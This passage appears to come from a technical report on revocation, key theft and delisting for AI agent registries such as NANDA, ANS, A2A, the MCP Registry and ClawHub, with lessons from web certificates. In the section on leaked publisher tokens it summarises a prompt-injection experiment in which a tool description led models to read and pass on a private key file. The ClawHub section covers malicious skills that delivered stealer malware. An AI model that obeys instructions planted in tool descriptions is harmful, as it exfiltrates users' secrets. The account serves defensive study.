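An OCSP query reveals to the issuer which website the visitor at a particular internet address is opening. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information, but Aas points out that an issuer could retain it by accident or be legally compelled to collect it. In an example from Longley and colleagues, a customer shows a driver's licence at a bar. If the bar checks the licence at an address used only for that licence, the issuer can learn where and when the customer is drinking.

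Status checks on agents would expose business relationships. If a café's purchasing agent checks the status of a bakery's ordering agent every morning, whoever runs the status server can see that the café buys from the bakery, and when it stops. Business agents often run on company servers, whose internet addresses may identify the company more readily than a home internet address identifies a person.

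In the W3C design, the client downloads the whole list, so the issuer learns only that somebody is interested in one of the credentials on it. The minimum length is meant to make that group large, but empty positions do not add privacy. If an issuer has vouched for only 40 agents, a download narrows the client's interest to those 40, however long the list is. A malicious issuer can restore tracking by giving each credential its own list. Longley and colleagues advise clients to cache lists and to fetch them through intermediaries that hide who is asking.

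A client that knows an agent's position in the status list can keep checking its bit after their business is over. This is a convenient way for a relying party with a standing order to learn of a change in the agent's status, but it may intrude on the privacy of an individual with a personal agent. The Recommendation suggests that issuers periodically reissue credentials with a new position, for example every three months.

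### Revocation checks in browsers

Browsers checked revocation badly for years. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues found that none of the built-in browsers on iPhones, Android phones and Windows phones checked whether a certificate had been revoked. In 2017 Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, in *CRLite*, still found that no major browser fully checked. They blamed the available mechanisms, each of which was incomplete, insecure, inefficient, slow to update or not private. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) puts some of the responsibility on browser makers, who often favoured efficiency over security.

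In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional for issuers and CRLs compulsory, both from March 2024, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt, which had published CRLs since 2022, removed the OCSP address from new certificates on 7 May 2025, as its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* had announced. It switched off the service on 6 August, after the last certificates with that address had expired. Aas gives privacy as the main reason for ending the service and the effort of running it as another.

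Even with CRLs compulsory, browsers still needed to receive their contents in a manageable size. Larisch and colleagues had proposed that a central server, the aggregator, collect all the revocations, compress them and send the result to every browser. The browser then checks each certificate on the user's device without waiting for a server, so the choice between soft and hard fail mostly disappears, and no issuer learns which websites the user visits.

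The compression stores hashed traces of the revoked certificates instead of their serial numbers. This can wrongly flag a valid certificate as revoked, but the aggregator has a list of all the valid certificates, so it can find these errors in advance and add corrections. Schanck, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found a more compact encoding that fits the status of all 900 million certificates into 6.7 megabytes. This is 54% smaller than the 2017 version and uses about 6.7 bits per revoked certificate.

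CRLite was also fast. Insufficient Coffee (2020) reports that in a test with users of Firefox Nightly, the browser's daily test version, OCSP was faster than CRLite in only about 1% of checks, and in half of those by less than 40 milliseconds. Firefox 142, released in 2025, was the first regular version to use CRLite, according to Neowin's *Firefox CRLite boosts security and privacy without compromise*. Mozilla says the updates take 300 KB a day and that other browsers store only a small fraction of all revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes Firefox as the only browser with fast and complete checks that do not reveal the user's browsing to anyone. Mozilla competes with these browsers, but its claims fit the earlier measurements.

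The data would be small enough for agent registries to copy CRLite. If issuers revoked agents' credentials at the same rate as web certificates, the status of a billion agents would take about 7.4 megabytes. But an aggregator also needs a complete inventory of valid credentials, which would be difficult to compile. The web has public logs in which issuers record their certificates. In NANDA's design, credentials are in documents on publishers' own servers or at third-party hosts, and Raskar and colleagues list transparency logs as an open question in their July 2026 draft. Distribution would also be harder, because Mozilla could deliver CRLite to its users in a browser update, while relying parties in an open agent network run software from many makers, each of which would have to add the check.

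### What the Agent Name Service specifies

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, describe a directory in which every agent has the same type of certificate as a website. Their Internet-Draft, dated May 2025, expired that November. When an agent's key leaks, for example, the issuer revokes its certificate through a CRL or OCSP, and the registry removes or flags its entry.

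The draft makes the status check part of the algorithm that verifies a chain of certificates. The algorithm identifies the issuer that signed the certificate, checks the certificate's status by CRL or OCSP, and returns "false" if the issuer has revoked it. Otherwise, it accepts the certificate if the signer is a trusted issuer, and repeats the procedure one level up if not. The algorithm always checks status, which phone browsers did not do, but it has no step for when the check returns no answer. A programmer who followed the steps literally would treat a certificate of unknown status as not revoked, go on to the next step and accept it, so the design would soft-fail without anyone having decided that it should.

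In the draft's lookup diagram, the directory service verifies the certificate chain and passes the verified endpoint to the requesting agent. Because any OCSP query comes from the directory, the directory sees who wanted the information but the issuer doesn't. The check happens at lookup, so if the issuer revokes the certificate a minute later, a client that has saved the endpoint won't find out from the directory unless it looks the agent up again.

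The web's public certificate issuers no longer have to offer OCSP, so agents that use their certificates have less choice between CRL and OCSP than the draft suggests. A directory with its own issuer could still run OCSP, but it would face the traffic and privacy problems that led Let's Encrypt to give it up.

### What NANDA specifies

In the 2025 design, Raskar and colleagues say the W3C's status list allows revocation in under a second, and in one place they say milliseconds. An issuer can change a bit that quickly, but a client finds out only when it next fetches the list. Revocation within a second therefore requires every client to hold a copy less than a second old. The ttl field allows this, since an issuer can set it to 1,000 milliseconds. If one million clients kept a single list that current, they would send a million requests a second, about seven times the peak load of Let's Encrypt's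 OCSP service. A client that fetched the list only when connecting to an agent would send fewer requests, but it would miss a revocation that came in the middle of a session.

The sample AgentFacts document in the paper does not yet support either approach. Its certification has a level, an issuer, an issue date and an expiry date, but no position on a revocation list and no address for one, so a client could not tell where to check for revocation. Raskar and colleagues leave the formal definition of revocation protocols to future work.

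The July 2026 draft provides the missing address in an optional field named revocationUrl. Its procedure for clients includes checking revocation status before fetching the agent's description, and it also recommends revocation information for the evidence that ties an identity to its record. The draft does not define what the address should return, which could be a W3C list, a one-line answer or something else. It also does not specify whether a client should accept or refuse the agent if the address does not respond, so two clients could both follow the draft and make opposite decisions.

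In the draft's example, the address for the bakery's agent is on the registry's domain and ends in "moon-orders". It evidently serves only this agent, an arrangement Longley and colleagues warn against because each check reveals to the registry who is interested in the bakery. A client that had fetched the agent's description from a third-party host for privacy would still reveal its interest when it checked the agent's status. In their privacy section, Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that lookups reveal relationships and planned actions, but they do not discuss status checks.

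Another example in the draft has no revocation address. John, an individual with a mailbox at an email provider, lists a personal agent, and the proof that he controls the mailbox is valid until 20 October 2026, three months after the date of the draft. If John's agent went wrong in the first week, a client with a saved copy of the record could check its status only at the registry.

### The rule about cached records

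Raskar and colleagues allow clients to cache records, but specify that a revoked or compromised target "MUST NOT remain usable solely because a cache has not ...". The target is the description, catalogue or gateway that the record points to.

A client cannot obey this rule with a cache alone. Suppose it saves the bakery's record at 9:00 with permission to keep it for an hour, the registry revokes the record at 9:10, and the client is about to place an order at 9:30. Its cache is the same as it would be if the registry had revoked nothing, so it will make the same decision in both cases. To decide differently, it needs information sent by the registry after the revocation. The client can request that information before it places the order (a fresh check), or the registry can send it unasked (a pushed notice).

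Fresh checks remove much of the benefit of caching. The client doesn't have to look up the bakery's address again, but it must contact a status server before each use. If the server doesn't respond, the client must refuse the agent, since accepting it would mean relying on the cache again. Read strictly, the rule therefore implies hard fail. It also rules out a status list with a five-minute cache lifetime, because the list is itself a cached copy.

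Pushed notices avoid the repeated queries. *PKI Safety Net* describes an earlier proposal, RevCast, in which issuers broadcast revocations by radio to anyone with a receiver. To send notices over the internet, the registry would have to know which clients hold a copy of the record, or clients would have to subscribe, and the July 2026 draft defines neither. Even a delivered revocation may not be enforced. In a fault test reported in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), servers received and stored a revocation, but the gateways behind one of them admitted 112 of 225 calls that they should have refused.

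On a weaker reading, a client that has learned of a revocation may not keep using the cached record just because its cache lifetime hasn't run out. Any client can follow that rule, but it doesn't protect clients that haven't heard of the revocation. The word "solely" allows this reading. It also fits with revocationUrl being optional, since a strict rule would seem to require that address. Raskar and colleagues separately recommend short validity periods for high-risk records, which would limit the damage on either reading.

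No status check can detect by itself that an agent has been compromised. Even a fresh check will pass a hijacked agent until somebody tells the issuer about the hijack, and automatic renewal has the same limitation.

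## Stolen signing keys

Expiry dates and status lists are only as trustworthy as their signatures, which a thief with the right private key can forge. The extent of the damage depends on whose key is stolen. An agent's listing can involve four keys, belonging to the agent, its publisher, the issuer of its credentials and the registry.

### Four keys

When an agent connects, it uses its own key to prove that it is the agent in the record. A thief with that key can sign messages, orders and receipts in the agent's name. The damage is normally limited to that agent, but it spreads if the key has other uses, such as signing the heartbeats that keep a parent agent's sub-agents active. After a leak, Huang and colleagues require that the old certificate be revoked and a new one issued. They also tell operators to protect private keys with hardware modules, secure enclaves or the operating system's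 key store.

A publisher signs the descriptions of all its agents with one key. If that key is stolen, a bakery with one agent has to sign one description again, while a company with 500 agents has to sign 500. In the July 2026 draft by Raskar and colleagues, clients get the address of the running program from the signed description, not from the registry's record, so an impostor with the bakery's key can forge a description that redirects its orders. The thief still has to get the forgery to clients, and the key does not give access to the hosting company's server where the bakery's description is stored. This is easier if clients accept descriptions from caches or other agents, because the signature is valid wherever the copy came from.

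A thief who steals an issuer's signing key can vouch for any agent, including agents the issuer has never examined. If the issuer uses the same key for its status lists, the thief can also sign a list that shows revoked agents as valid. The 2025 design by Raskar and colleagues lets clients choose which issuers to accept, so a client can drop a compromised one. But issuers may also cross-sign, or vouch for each other's credentials. Every issuer that has cross-signed the stolen key has to withdraw its signature too, or some clients will still accept the thief's credentials because of the cross-signature. The design also offers a good defence by letting clients require at least two independent audits, since a thief would then need the keys of two issuers.

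As with renewals, signing is the quick part of replacing the legitimate credentials. If the issuer no longer trusts its own records and staff spend ten minutes on each agent, replacing 10,000 credentials takes about 1,667 staff hours.

The registry signs its answers to lookups with its key, so a thief who has the key can sign a false address for any agent in the index. To deliver the false address to clients, the thief would usually also have to intercept traffic or break into the registry's server. NANDA's 2025 design makes this easier because it lets clients pass signed index records to one another, and a forged record could spread the same way.

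Huang and colleagues try to contain such a theft in the Agent Name Service (ANS) by giving the registry and the agents separate trust anchors (the issuers a client trusts directly), so a thief with the registry's key cannot make agents' certificates. But the draft's lookup algorithm verifies the agent's certificate and the registry's signature on the address without checking that the certificate and address belong together. A thief could send a false address with the bakery's genuine certificate, which is public, and both checks would succeed. The client would discover the fraud only when it connected and asked for proof that the other side held the bakery's private key.

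A second gap in the same algorithm is that it checks revocation only for the agent's certificate. The draft requires a registry's certificate to be revoked immediately if its key leaks, but software that implemented the algorithm as written would keep accepting the stolen key.

| Key | What a thief can sign | Agents affected | Who can revoke it | What needs reissuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Messages in the agent's name | One | The issuer that vouches for the key | That agent's credential |
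| Publisher's | Descriptions with false addresses or skills | All of the publisher's agents | The publisher, or whoever vouches for its key | Every description, and any evidence that names the key |
| Issuer's | Credentials for any agent, and perhaps status lists | All agents the issuer vouches for, and any the thief invents | A higher issuer, or each relying party separately | Every credential from that key |
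| Registry's | False answers to lookups | Every agent in the index | The issuer of the registry's certificate, if it has one | Every index record |

### The DigiNotar breach

The best-documented theft of an issuer's signing power happened on the web in 2011, at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that browsers trusted and the Dutch government used. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten et al., 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on the break-in, the intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June and produced the first forged certificates on 10 July, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar noticed forgeries on 19 July and revoked the ones it found, but it missed the Google certificate and did not tell the public.

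In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the forgery. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, which also disabled the certificates of its honest customers. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations in early September, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

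DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware modules, which sign on request without releasing the key, and the intruder got the modules to sign. Huang and colleagues recommend the same hardware for agents. It would stop a thief from copying a key, but a thief who controlled the computer that sends the requests could still get it to sign.

Revoking the forged certificates one by one could not have ended the breach either, because DigiNotar could not identify them all. Fox-IT counted 531, but the investigators also found serial numbers that matched no certificate they knew of, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar's status server made matters worse by returning "good" for every serial number that was not on the revoked list. The server received requests about the forged Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar later changed the server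 to reject every serial number it did not recognise.

NANDA's status lists would not catch credentials forged with an issuer's stolen key. The thief can give a forged credential any position where the bit is zero, and a client will read it as valid. Clients could reject the forgery only if the issuer published a list of the credentials it really issued, or if they stopped accepting the key altogether.

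### Changing a key without cancelling the old one

Rotating a key means starting to sign with a new one, and revoking it means telling relying parties to stop accepting the old one. An owner can do one without the other, though Raskar and colleagues promise "sub-second revocation and key rotation" as a single guarantee in their 2025 paper.

Suppose the bakery switches from key A to key B on Monday, and on Tuesday a thief signs a false description with A. A client that still has A's public key will find the signature valid, because the check does not depend on whether the bakery still uses the key. In a routine key change, the owner wants old signatures to keep working so that clients can verify older documents while the new ones spread. After a theft, the same overlap also lets clients accept descriptions signed by the thief.

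Website operators faced this situation in April 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key. The right response was to repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Liang Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) tracked the certificates of the million most popular domains. Three weeks after the disclosure, operators had reissued fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%, so perhaps half of the operators who got a new certificate left the old one valid. Revocations also fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand.

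Some operators replaced their certificates without changing the key. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) found that only about 10% of the popular sites still vulnerable about two days after the disclosure replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites that did, 14% reused the same private key. A new certificate for a stolen key gives no protection, because the thief can use it too.

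These operators had strong reasons to act and saw reminders in worldwide publicity. A small publisher whose agent's key leaks without publicity will probably do worse unless the software handles both steps. Publishers using ANS have another reason to delay replacing a key. Huang and colleagues derive each agent's identifier in the audit trail from a hash of its public key, so an agent with a new key gets a new identifier, which somebody has to link to the agent's earlier history.

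### Signed Agent Cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol, originally from Google, through which agents send one another tasks. An A2A agent publishes its description as an Agent Card, the format the bakery uses in NANDA's July 2026 draft. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes how a client verifies a signed card:

1. It puts the card's text into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of the fields, so that both sides compute the signature over identical bytes.
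2. It reads the key's label, called `kid`, from the signature's header, and the web address of the publisher's key file, called `jku`.
3. It fetches the key file, picks out the key with that label and checks the signature.

A publisher can withdraw a stolen key by deleting it from the key file. Clients that fetch the file after that cannot verify any card signed with the key, including the publisher's own. Clients that stored a copy of the key can still verify those cards. In a code example from the documentation of AG2, a toolkit for building agents, the header contains no address for a key file, and the function that looks up keys returns the same key whatever label it receives. Withdrawing that key would require changing the client's program.

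The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys to verify cards, but it defines no way for clients to find out that a publisher has revoked a key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a software vendor, leaves the operator to decide what happens when a key or card is revoked.

A card may carry several signatures to make key rotation easier. According to AG2, one valid signature is enough, so a client accepts cards signed with either the old key or the new one during the change. After a theft, however, a card signed only with the stolen key still passes verification until the client stops trusting that key.

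A thief whose key no longer works can still remove the card's signature. The specification makes signing optional and recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present, so a client that does no more than this will accept an unsigned card. The Python software that Ghumare describes is safer because it raises an error when the signature is missing, but only if the programmer calls the check.

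Even without the stolen key, an impostor can publish a new key in a key file on another domain and use it to sign a copy of the bakery's card with only the order address changed. Ghumare notes that the client has to decide separately whose key it is.

### Signatures with false dates

The date on a signature is unreliable because the signer writes it, so a thief who has the key can write any date. Suppose a thief copies the bakery's key on 3 March and the bakery discovers this on 10 March. If the revocation notice covers only signatures dated 3 March or later, the thief can date a forgery 2 March. The client must then either accept the forgery or reject every document the bakery ever signed with that key.

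With a trusted timestamp, a third party vouches for the time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) standardised one method at the IETF as the *Time-Stamp Protocol*. The bakery sends a digest of its signed document to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the digest and the time together, and returns the result. A client can then reject any bakery signature that the service did not stamp before the cut-off date. On 10 March the thief cannot get a stamp for 2 March unless the service cooperates or its own key has been stolen.

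Timestamps do not help with forgeries made between the theft and its discovery, because the thief could have obtained genuine stamps on any day from 3 to 10 March. The bakery has to set the cut-off no later than the theft, but it may not know when that was. If it chooses 1 March to be safe, it must re-sign the honest documents it signed after that date. If it chooses 10 March, a week of forgeries stays valid. The web's revocation lists have an optional field for the date when the owner thinks the key leaked, separate from the revocation date, but the owner still has to guess when that was.

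An append-only public log lets the owner of a signing key find out about forgeries. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes such a log for web certificates. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the entire log. The operator signs that hash, and other people keep copies of it. If the operator later inserted a forgery among older entries, the final hash would no longer be consistent with the saved ones. To prove that one entry is in a log of a billion, the operator must supply about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is a little more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, they total 960 bytes, less than an AgentFacts document.

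If clients refuse descriptions that are not in the log, a thief has to publish each forgery where the bakery can see it. The bakery's software can watch the log for entries the bakery did not make and raise the alarm within minutes, instead of waiting for a customer to complain. The log does not have to check for forgeries, since the bakery knows what it has signed. If clients also accept descriptions that are not in the log, the thief will leave the forgery out and the bakery's software will not detect it.

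In 2025, Raskar and colleagues named the lack of a transparent, append-only log as one of the problems to solve, because without one nobody could assign blame when agents misbehave across borders. Their July 2026 draft still doesn't specify a log. It recommends an auditable history of changes but leaves auditable recovery procedures for later work.

For an agent's description, the bakery can mostly avoid the problem of dating signatures by rejecting everything signed with the old key and signing the current description again with a new one, because customers don't need old versions to place an order. Timestamps and logs matter more for documents that keep their value, such as receipts, audit reports and permissions one agent has granted another.

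### When owner and thief both claim the name

To recover from a theft, the owner has to persuade the registry to replace the stolen key. Suppose the bakery sends the request "replace key A with key B" and signs it with A. The thief, who also has A, sends "replace key A with key C". Both signatures are valid. If the registry follows the first request, the thief has the advantage of knowing about the theft before the bakery does. If the registry follows the latest request and still accepts A, the two can replace each other's keys indefinitely. The registry needs evidence that does not depend on A.

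In their July 2026 draft, Raskar and colleagues recommend that a recovery procedure require evidence at least as strong as that behind the existing binding, the record that ties an identity to its description. They also forbid registry administrators to transfer a binding based on a display name, a brand claim or an unauthenticated support request alone. Under this rule, an impostor could not take over Moon Bakery's listing just by writing to the help desk under the bakery's name.

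The bakery originally proved its claim by placing a file on its own website. To recover, it can place a new file there that names key B. A thief who has only the signing key cannot do this, so the bakery's claim prevails. The draft also requires the registry to authenticate whoever asks for recovery and validate the evidence, which helps the bakery.

The result changes if the thief has also stolen the website password, because the thief can then place a file there as easily as the bakery can, and the evidence is as strong as before. The rule would even let the thief "recover" a listing that the bakery had never lost. Independent evidence might settle the matter, such as confirmation from the company where the bakery registered its domain, which the draft lists as one possible way to validate a domain. But the draft doesn't rank types of evidence, so each registry would have to decide whether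 this confirmation counts as stronger. The rule is also only a recommendation ("SHOULD"), whereas the ban on weak transfers is compulsory.

A personal agent is more exposed because John's evidence is control of a mailbox, and anyone who takes over the mailbox can present the same evidence. If John loses access to it, he can no longer do so. To help him, a registry has to accept some other evidence that an impostor couldn't also supply.

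Sometimes a stranger can acquire the original evidence without stealing it. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined 67,057 listings of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. Four of the catalogues link to code hosted elsewhere, and nearly all the servers in them were on GitHub, which makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. They found 1,379 dead links in these catalogues. For 212 of them, anybody could have registered the old account name, created a server at the same address and inherited the listing. Another 304 listings were open to a similar takeover because the owner had renamed the account and left the old name free.

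If a registry accepted control of a GitHub account name as proof, anyone who later took over the name would have evidence as strong as the original publisher's. A registry could prevent this by recording the account's permanent number along with the name. The draft requires a registry's record to identify who governs a platform identity, and it refers clients to that platform's rules, but those rules allow the name to change hands.

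### Committing to the next key in advance

Smith (2019) proposes a way to settle the contest in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure*, or KERI. The owner decides on the next key before anybody has stolen the current one:

1. At the start, the bakery generates two pairs of keys, A and B. It publishes A's public key and a hash of B's public key, and locks B's private key away.
2. The bakery signs its everyday documents with A.
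3. To change keys, it reveals B's public key and signs the change with B's private key. The same message contains a hash of the public key of a third pair, C.
4. Anyone can hash the revealed key and check that it matches the hash from step 1.

A thief who has stolen key A can sign false documents until the bakery replaces it with key B. The thief cannot replace key A, because the new key must match the published hash, and the hash does not reveal key B. The registry no longer has to judge competing claims, because only the bakery's request can match the hash.

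This works only if the thief has not also taken B. If a bakery keeps both keys in the same folder, the thief will probably get both and can then lock the bakery out for good by switching to a new key. If the bakery misplaces B, it cannot change keys without returning to the registry with other evidence, which brings back the problem of recovery. Larger publishers could divide control of B among several people. A small business would more likely leave it with a hosting company, which could then take over the name.

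A thief who obtains both keys could also create a second history by signing a different change from the owner's and showing it to clients that have not seen the owner's. KERI uses witnesses, which are independent servers that sign receipts for the first version they see. Clients can then detect a second version, but only if they consult the witnesses, just as they have to consult a log.

NANDA's draft does not adopt this method but is compatible with it. For identities that belong to another system, such as decentralised identifiers, clients follow that system's rules on keys. A publisher whose identifier used advance commitment could therefore list the identifier in NandaIndex and keep the protection, as long as clients had the software to check the commitment.

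### Leaked publisher tokens

Some publishers of agent tools have exposed their credentials. In mid-2025 Li and Gao searched 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so, a public catalogue of MCP servers, and found nine GitHub access tokens. Five still worked in July 2025. The catalogue offered publishers a template for a GitHub tool that needs a token. Some publishers seem to have misunderstood it and pasted in their own tokens, though their servers had nothing to do with that tool.

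An access token is a secret string that gives its holder the owner's permissions, with no signature required. An attacker who has one could change the code and tool descriptions in the owner's public projects. For relying parties, this is similar to the theft of a publisher's key, because the changes come from the right account at the right address. If the publisher's release system signs new versions automatically, it will also sign the attacker's version.

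Nine tokens in 5,659 configurations is a rate of about 0.16%. Li and Gao tested each token with a single harmless request, and they did not report that anyone had misused the tokens. The count covers one catalogue and leaves out tokens that publishers exposed elsewhere.

Their other experiments indicate what an attacker might do next. They wrote a tool that adds two numbers, with a description that told the model to first read a private key file on the user's computer and pass on its contents. They then tested several such attacks in four applications, with five trials for each combination of application and model. When the instructions called for a tool built into the application, such as its file reader, Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in every trial in all four applications. GPT-4o, which they tested in three of the applications, followed them in one to four of the five trials in each. These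 models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the experiments show how one leaked token could lead to the theft of many users' signing keys.

If a catalogue page exposes a publisher's token, the publisher has to revoke it at GitHub, then check whether anybody has changed the code in the meantime. Deleting the token from the page does not cancel it, and somebody may already have copied it. Creating a new token does not cancel the old one either, since GitHub lets an account have several at once.

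### A hijacked agent with a new key

Replacing the signing key does not stop an attacker who is steering the bakery's agent with a malicious order, because the agent will load the new key and continue as before. A hardware module does not stop the attacker either, because it will sign whatever the agent sends it.

The bakery has to stop the agent or take away its permissions, and remove the malicious order from anything the agent will read again. If the agent could read its own key file, the attacker may have told it to send the key as well, so the bakery also needs a new key. It should install the new key only after it has cleaned up the agent, because otherwise the agent can send the attacker that one too.

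## Removing an agent from an index and its copies

A registry can delist an agent without help from the agent's publisher or credential issuers, but it controls only its own answers to lookups. Suppose NandaIndex drops the bakery's ordering agent at noon. A café that first looks up the agent at 12:05 gets no address. Another café that ordered last week and saved the address can order again. A third that fetched the record at 11:50 may reuse it until the cache lifetime ends. If the bakery had also given its customers a program to install, every installed copy would keep working.

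The first café may not learn that anything is wrong. In the July 2026 draft by Raskar and colleagues, a lookup returns the same empty list whether an agent has been removed or was never registered. They recommend that software distinguish "revoked" from "not found", and a registry that did so could warn the café against using a copy from elsewhere. Clients may also cache the empty list. If the registry restores the listing after the bakery has cleaned up its agent, those clients won't find it until the cached list expires.

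### Hiding, deprecating, marking as deleted and erasing

When a registry hides a listing, it keeps the record but stops showing it to the public. This suits cases that still need review, because the registry can restore the listing unchanged.

A deprecated agent still appears in lookups, but with a warning. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a registry for a company's own agents that works this way. The company retires a deprecated agent only after a grace period (30 days in their example), once its users have moved to another agent and its traffic has stopped. This suits an outdated agent but is far too slow for a hijacked one, so Kang and Wang add an emergency step that removes an agent from discovery at once. Retiring an agent in their system also shuts down its program, which an open registry cannot do. They tested the system on six agents and only simulated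 a demotion.

When a registry marks a record as deleted, it drops the record from ordinary lists but still returns it to anyone who asks for it specifically. Erasing a record means removing or overwriting its contents, which is necessary if the contents are harmful, for example because they include someone's home address. But if the registry erases the record completely, nothing remains to show holders of old copies that it withdrew the agent.

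| Act | What a new lookup finds | What the holder of an old copy can find out | How the agent returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Nothing | Little, unless the registry explains the gap | The registry shows the listing again |
| Deprecating | The agent, with a warning | The warning, at the next check | The registry or publisher removes the warning |
| Marking as deleted | Nothing in ordinary lists | The status "deleted", if the client asks for the record | The registry or publisher changes the status |
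| Erasing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the registry keeps a marker | The publisher registers again |

### What the MCP Registry removes

The MCP Registry, the official catalogue of MCP servers, is still in preview. Under its moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function. They do not remove servers that are low quality, have security vulnerabilities, do the same thing as other servers or provide adult content. They prefer to keep the registry open and leave closer moderation to the package registries that hold the code and to downstream registries. They have limited capacity for moderation and advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

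Suppose the bakery's ordering agent were a listed server and a customer hijacked it through a flaw in its program. The maintainers would seem to have no ground for removing it, since they don't remove servers for having vulnerabilities. If the bakery took money for cakes it never delivered, it might be breaking the law. But the policy's examples of illegal content are obscenity, copyright violations and hacking tools, and the maintainers would have to investigate a commercial dispute to apply the policy here. They could remove an impostor's server if it contained malware, but a server that only collected payments would look like an ordinary shop.

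The MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs people who find a malicious server to report it first to the package registry that holds the code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and then on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. Reporting it only to the MCP Registry would not be enough, because that registry stores descriptions of servers and not the software. A user who knows a package's name can still install it from npm after the MCP Registry has removed the entry.

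To take a server down from the MCP Registry, an administrator runs a script that sets the server's status to "deleted". The server's description stays readable through the registry's API. Administrators can overwrite the description, but the registry's *Admin Operations* reserves this mostly for cases where the law requires it, and they cannot change the server's name. A program that requests a deleted server by name therefore receives a normal-looking record, and must check the status field to detect that the maintainers have withdrawn the server.

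Publishers can also delete their own servers. A code change that the MCP Registry (2026) adopted in February lets them switch a server between "active", "deprecated" and "deleted", with an optional message of up to 500 characters. In May the *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed "Currently, no" as the answer to whether publishers can delete a server, but that answer seems to be out of date.

All of these changes are reversible, and anyone with permission to publish a server can make them. The description of the code change mentions no exception for servers that a moderator has deleted. Unless the registry blocks this some other way, a publisher of malware could set its server back to "active", and the registry would then automatically clear the message explaining the removal.

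A publisher who believes the maintainers removed a server by mistake can appeal by opening a GitHub issue that names the server and explains why it does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for a decision and does not require a second person to review the case.

Mistaken removals happen at larger registries too. NuGet, Microsoft's package registry for .NET software, found a deceptive web address in one package. Its automated systems then flagged related packages as potentially unsafe because of their dependencies, and NuGet deleted legitimate ones. It later restored them all. If it had permanently erased them, their publishers would have had to upload them again.

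### Holds and bans at ClawHub

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. It distributes "skills", which are packages of instructions, often with code, that extend what the assistant can do. ClawHub hosts the packages itself, so it can withdraw a skill and stop new downloads from its own servers.

According to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report malicious listings, impersonation and misleading descriptions. After a severe finding, ClawHub can place the listing or its publisher on hold. It may hide the publisher's existing skills and keep new ones hidden until someone has reviewed the case. In serious cases it bans the account, which disables its access tokens. The MCP Registry's moderation policy covers only servers and includes no corresponding sanction for their publishers.

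The owner of a hidden skill can see what the scanners found, correct the problem and upload a new version. ClawHub lifts a hold if it confirms that the finding was a false positive, and banned users can appeal through a form.

In February 2026 OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a feature that automatically hides any ClawHub skill with more than three reports, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). This avoids waiting for a moderator, but it also lets anyone with four accounts hide a competitor's skill. ClawHub can act against accounts that abuse reporting, though their owners can replace them for free.

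Security scanners do not reliably show which skills to remove either. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered, or 38%. If ClawHub hid every skill that any one scanner flagged, it would probably hide many legitimate ones, but waiting for all three to agree would leave up some skills that one scanner had correctly identified as malicious. User feedback helps little, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

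### The malicious skills of early 2026

According to Secure Blink, attackers began a large malware campaign on ClawHub by publishing at least 14 skills on 27–29 January 2026. By 1 February, a larger wave had brought the total to more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. Koi Security disclosed the campaign that day and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's audit of 2,857 skills found that 341 (12%) were malicious, according to The Hacker News (2026). Of these, 335 told users to install Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs, disguised as a prerequisite. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

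Analysts kept finding more malicious skills. By 5 February they had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Accounts conflict on when ClawHub removed the malicious skills. Dumbris (2026) writes in *341 Malicious Skills, Zero Registry Checks* that ClawHub pulled the 341 skills on 29 January, two days after the first uploads. ClawHub cannot have removed all of them that day if attackers were still uploading on 1 February. Intelligibberish, citing the security company Snyk, reports that ClawHub removed a malicious skill named "clawhub" on 3 February, after 7,743 downloads. If the attackers uploaded it with the first wave, it was available for about a week.

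The number of infected machines is probably lower than 7,743, because some people download a skill twice or never run it. Delisting the skill did not remove the malware from infected machines. The malware collected passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and private keys that give access to other computers, so victims also had to replace whatever the attackers had copied.

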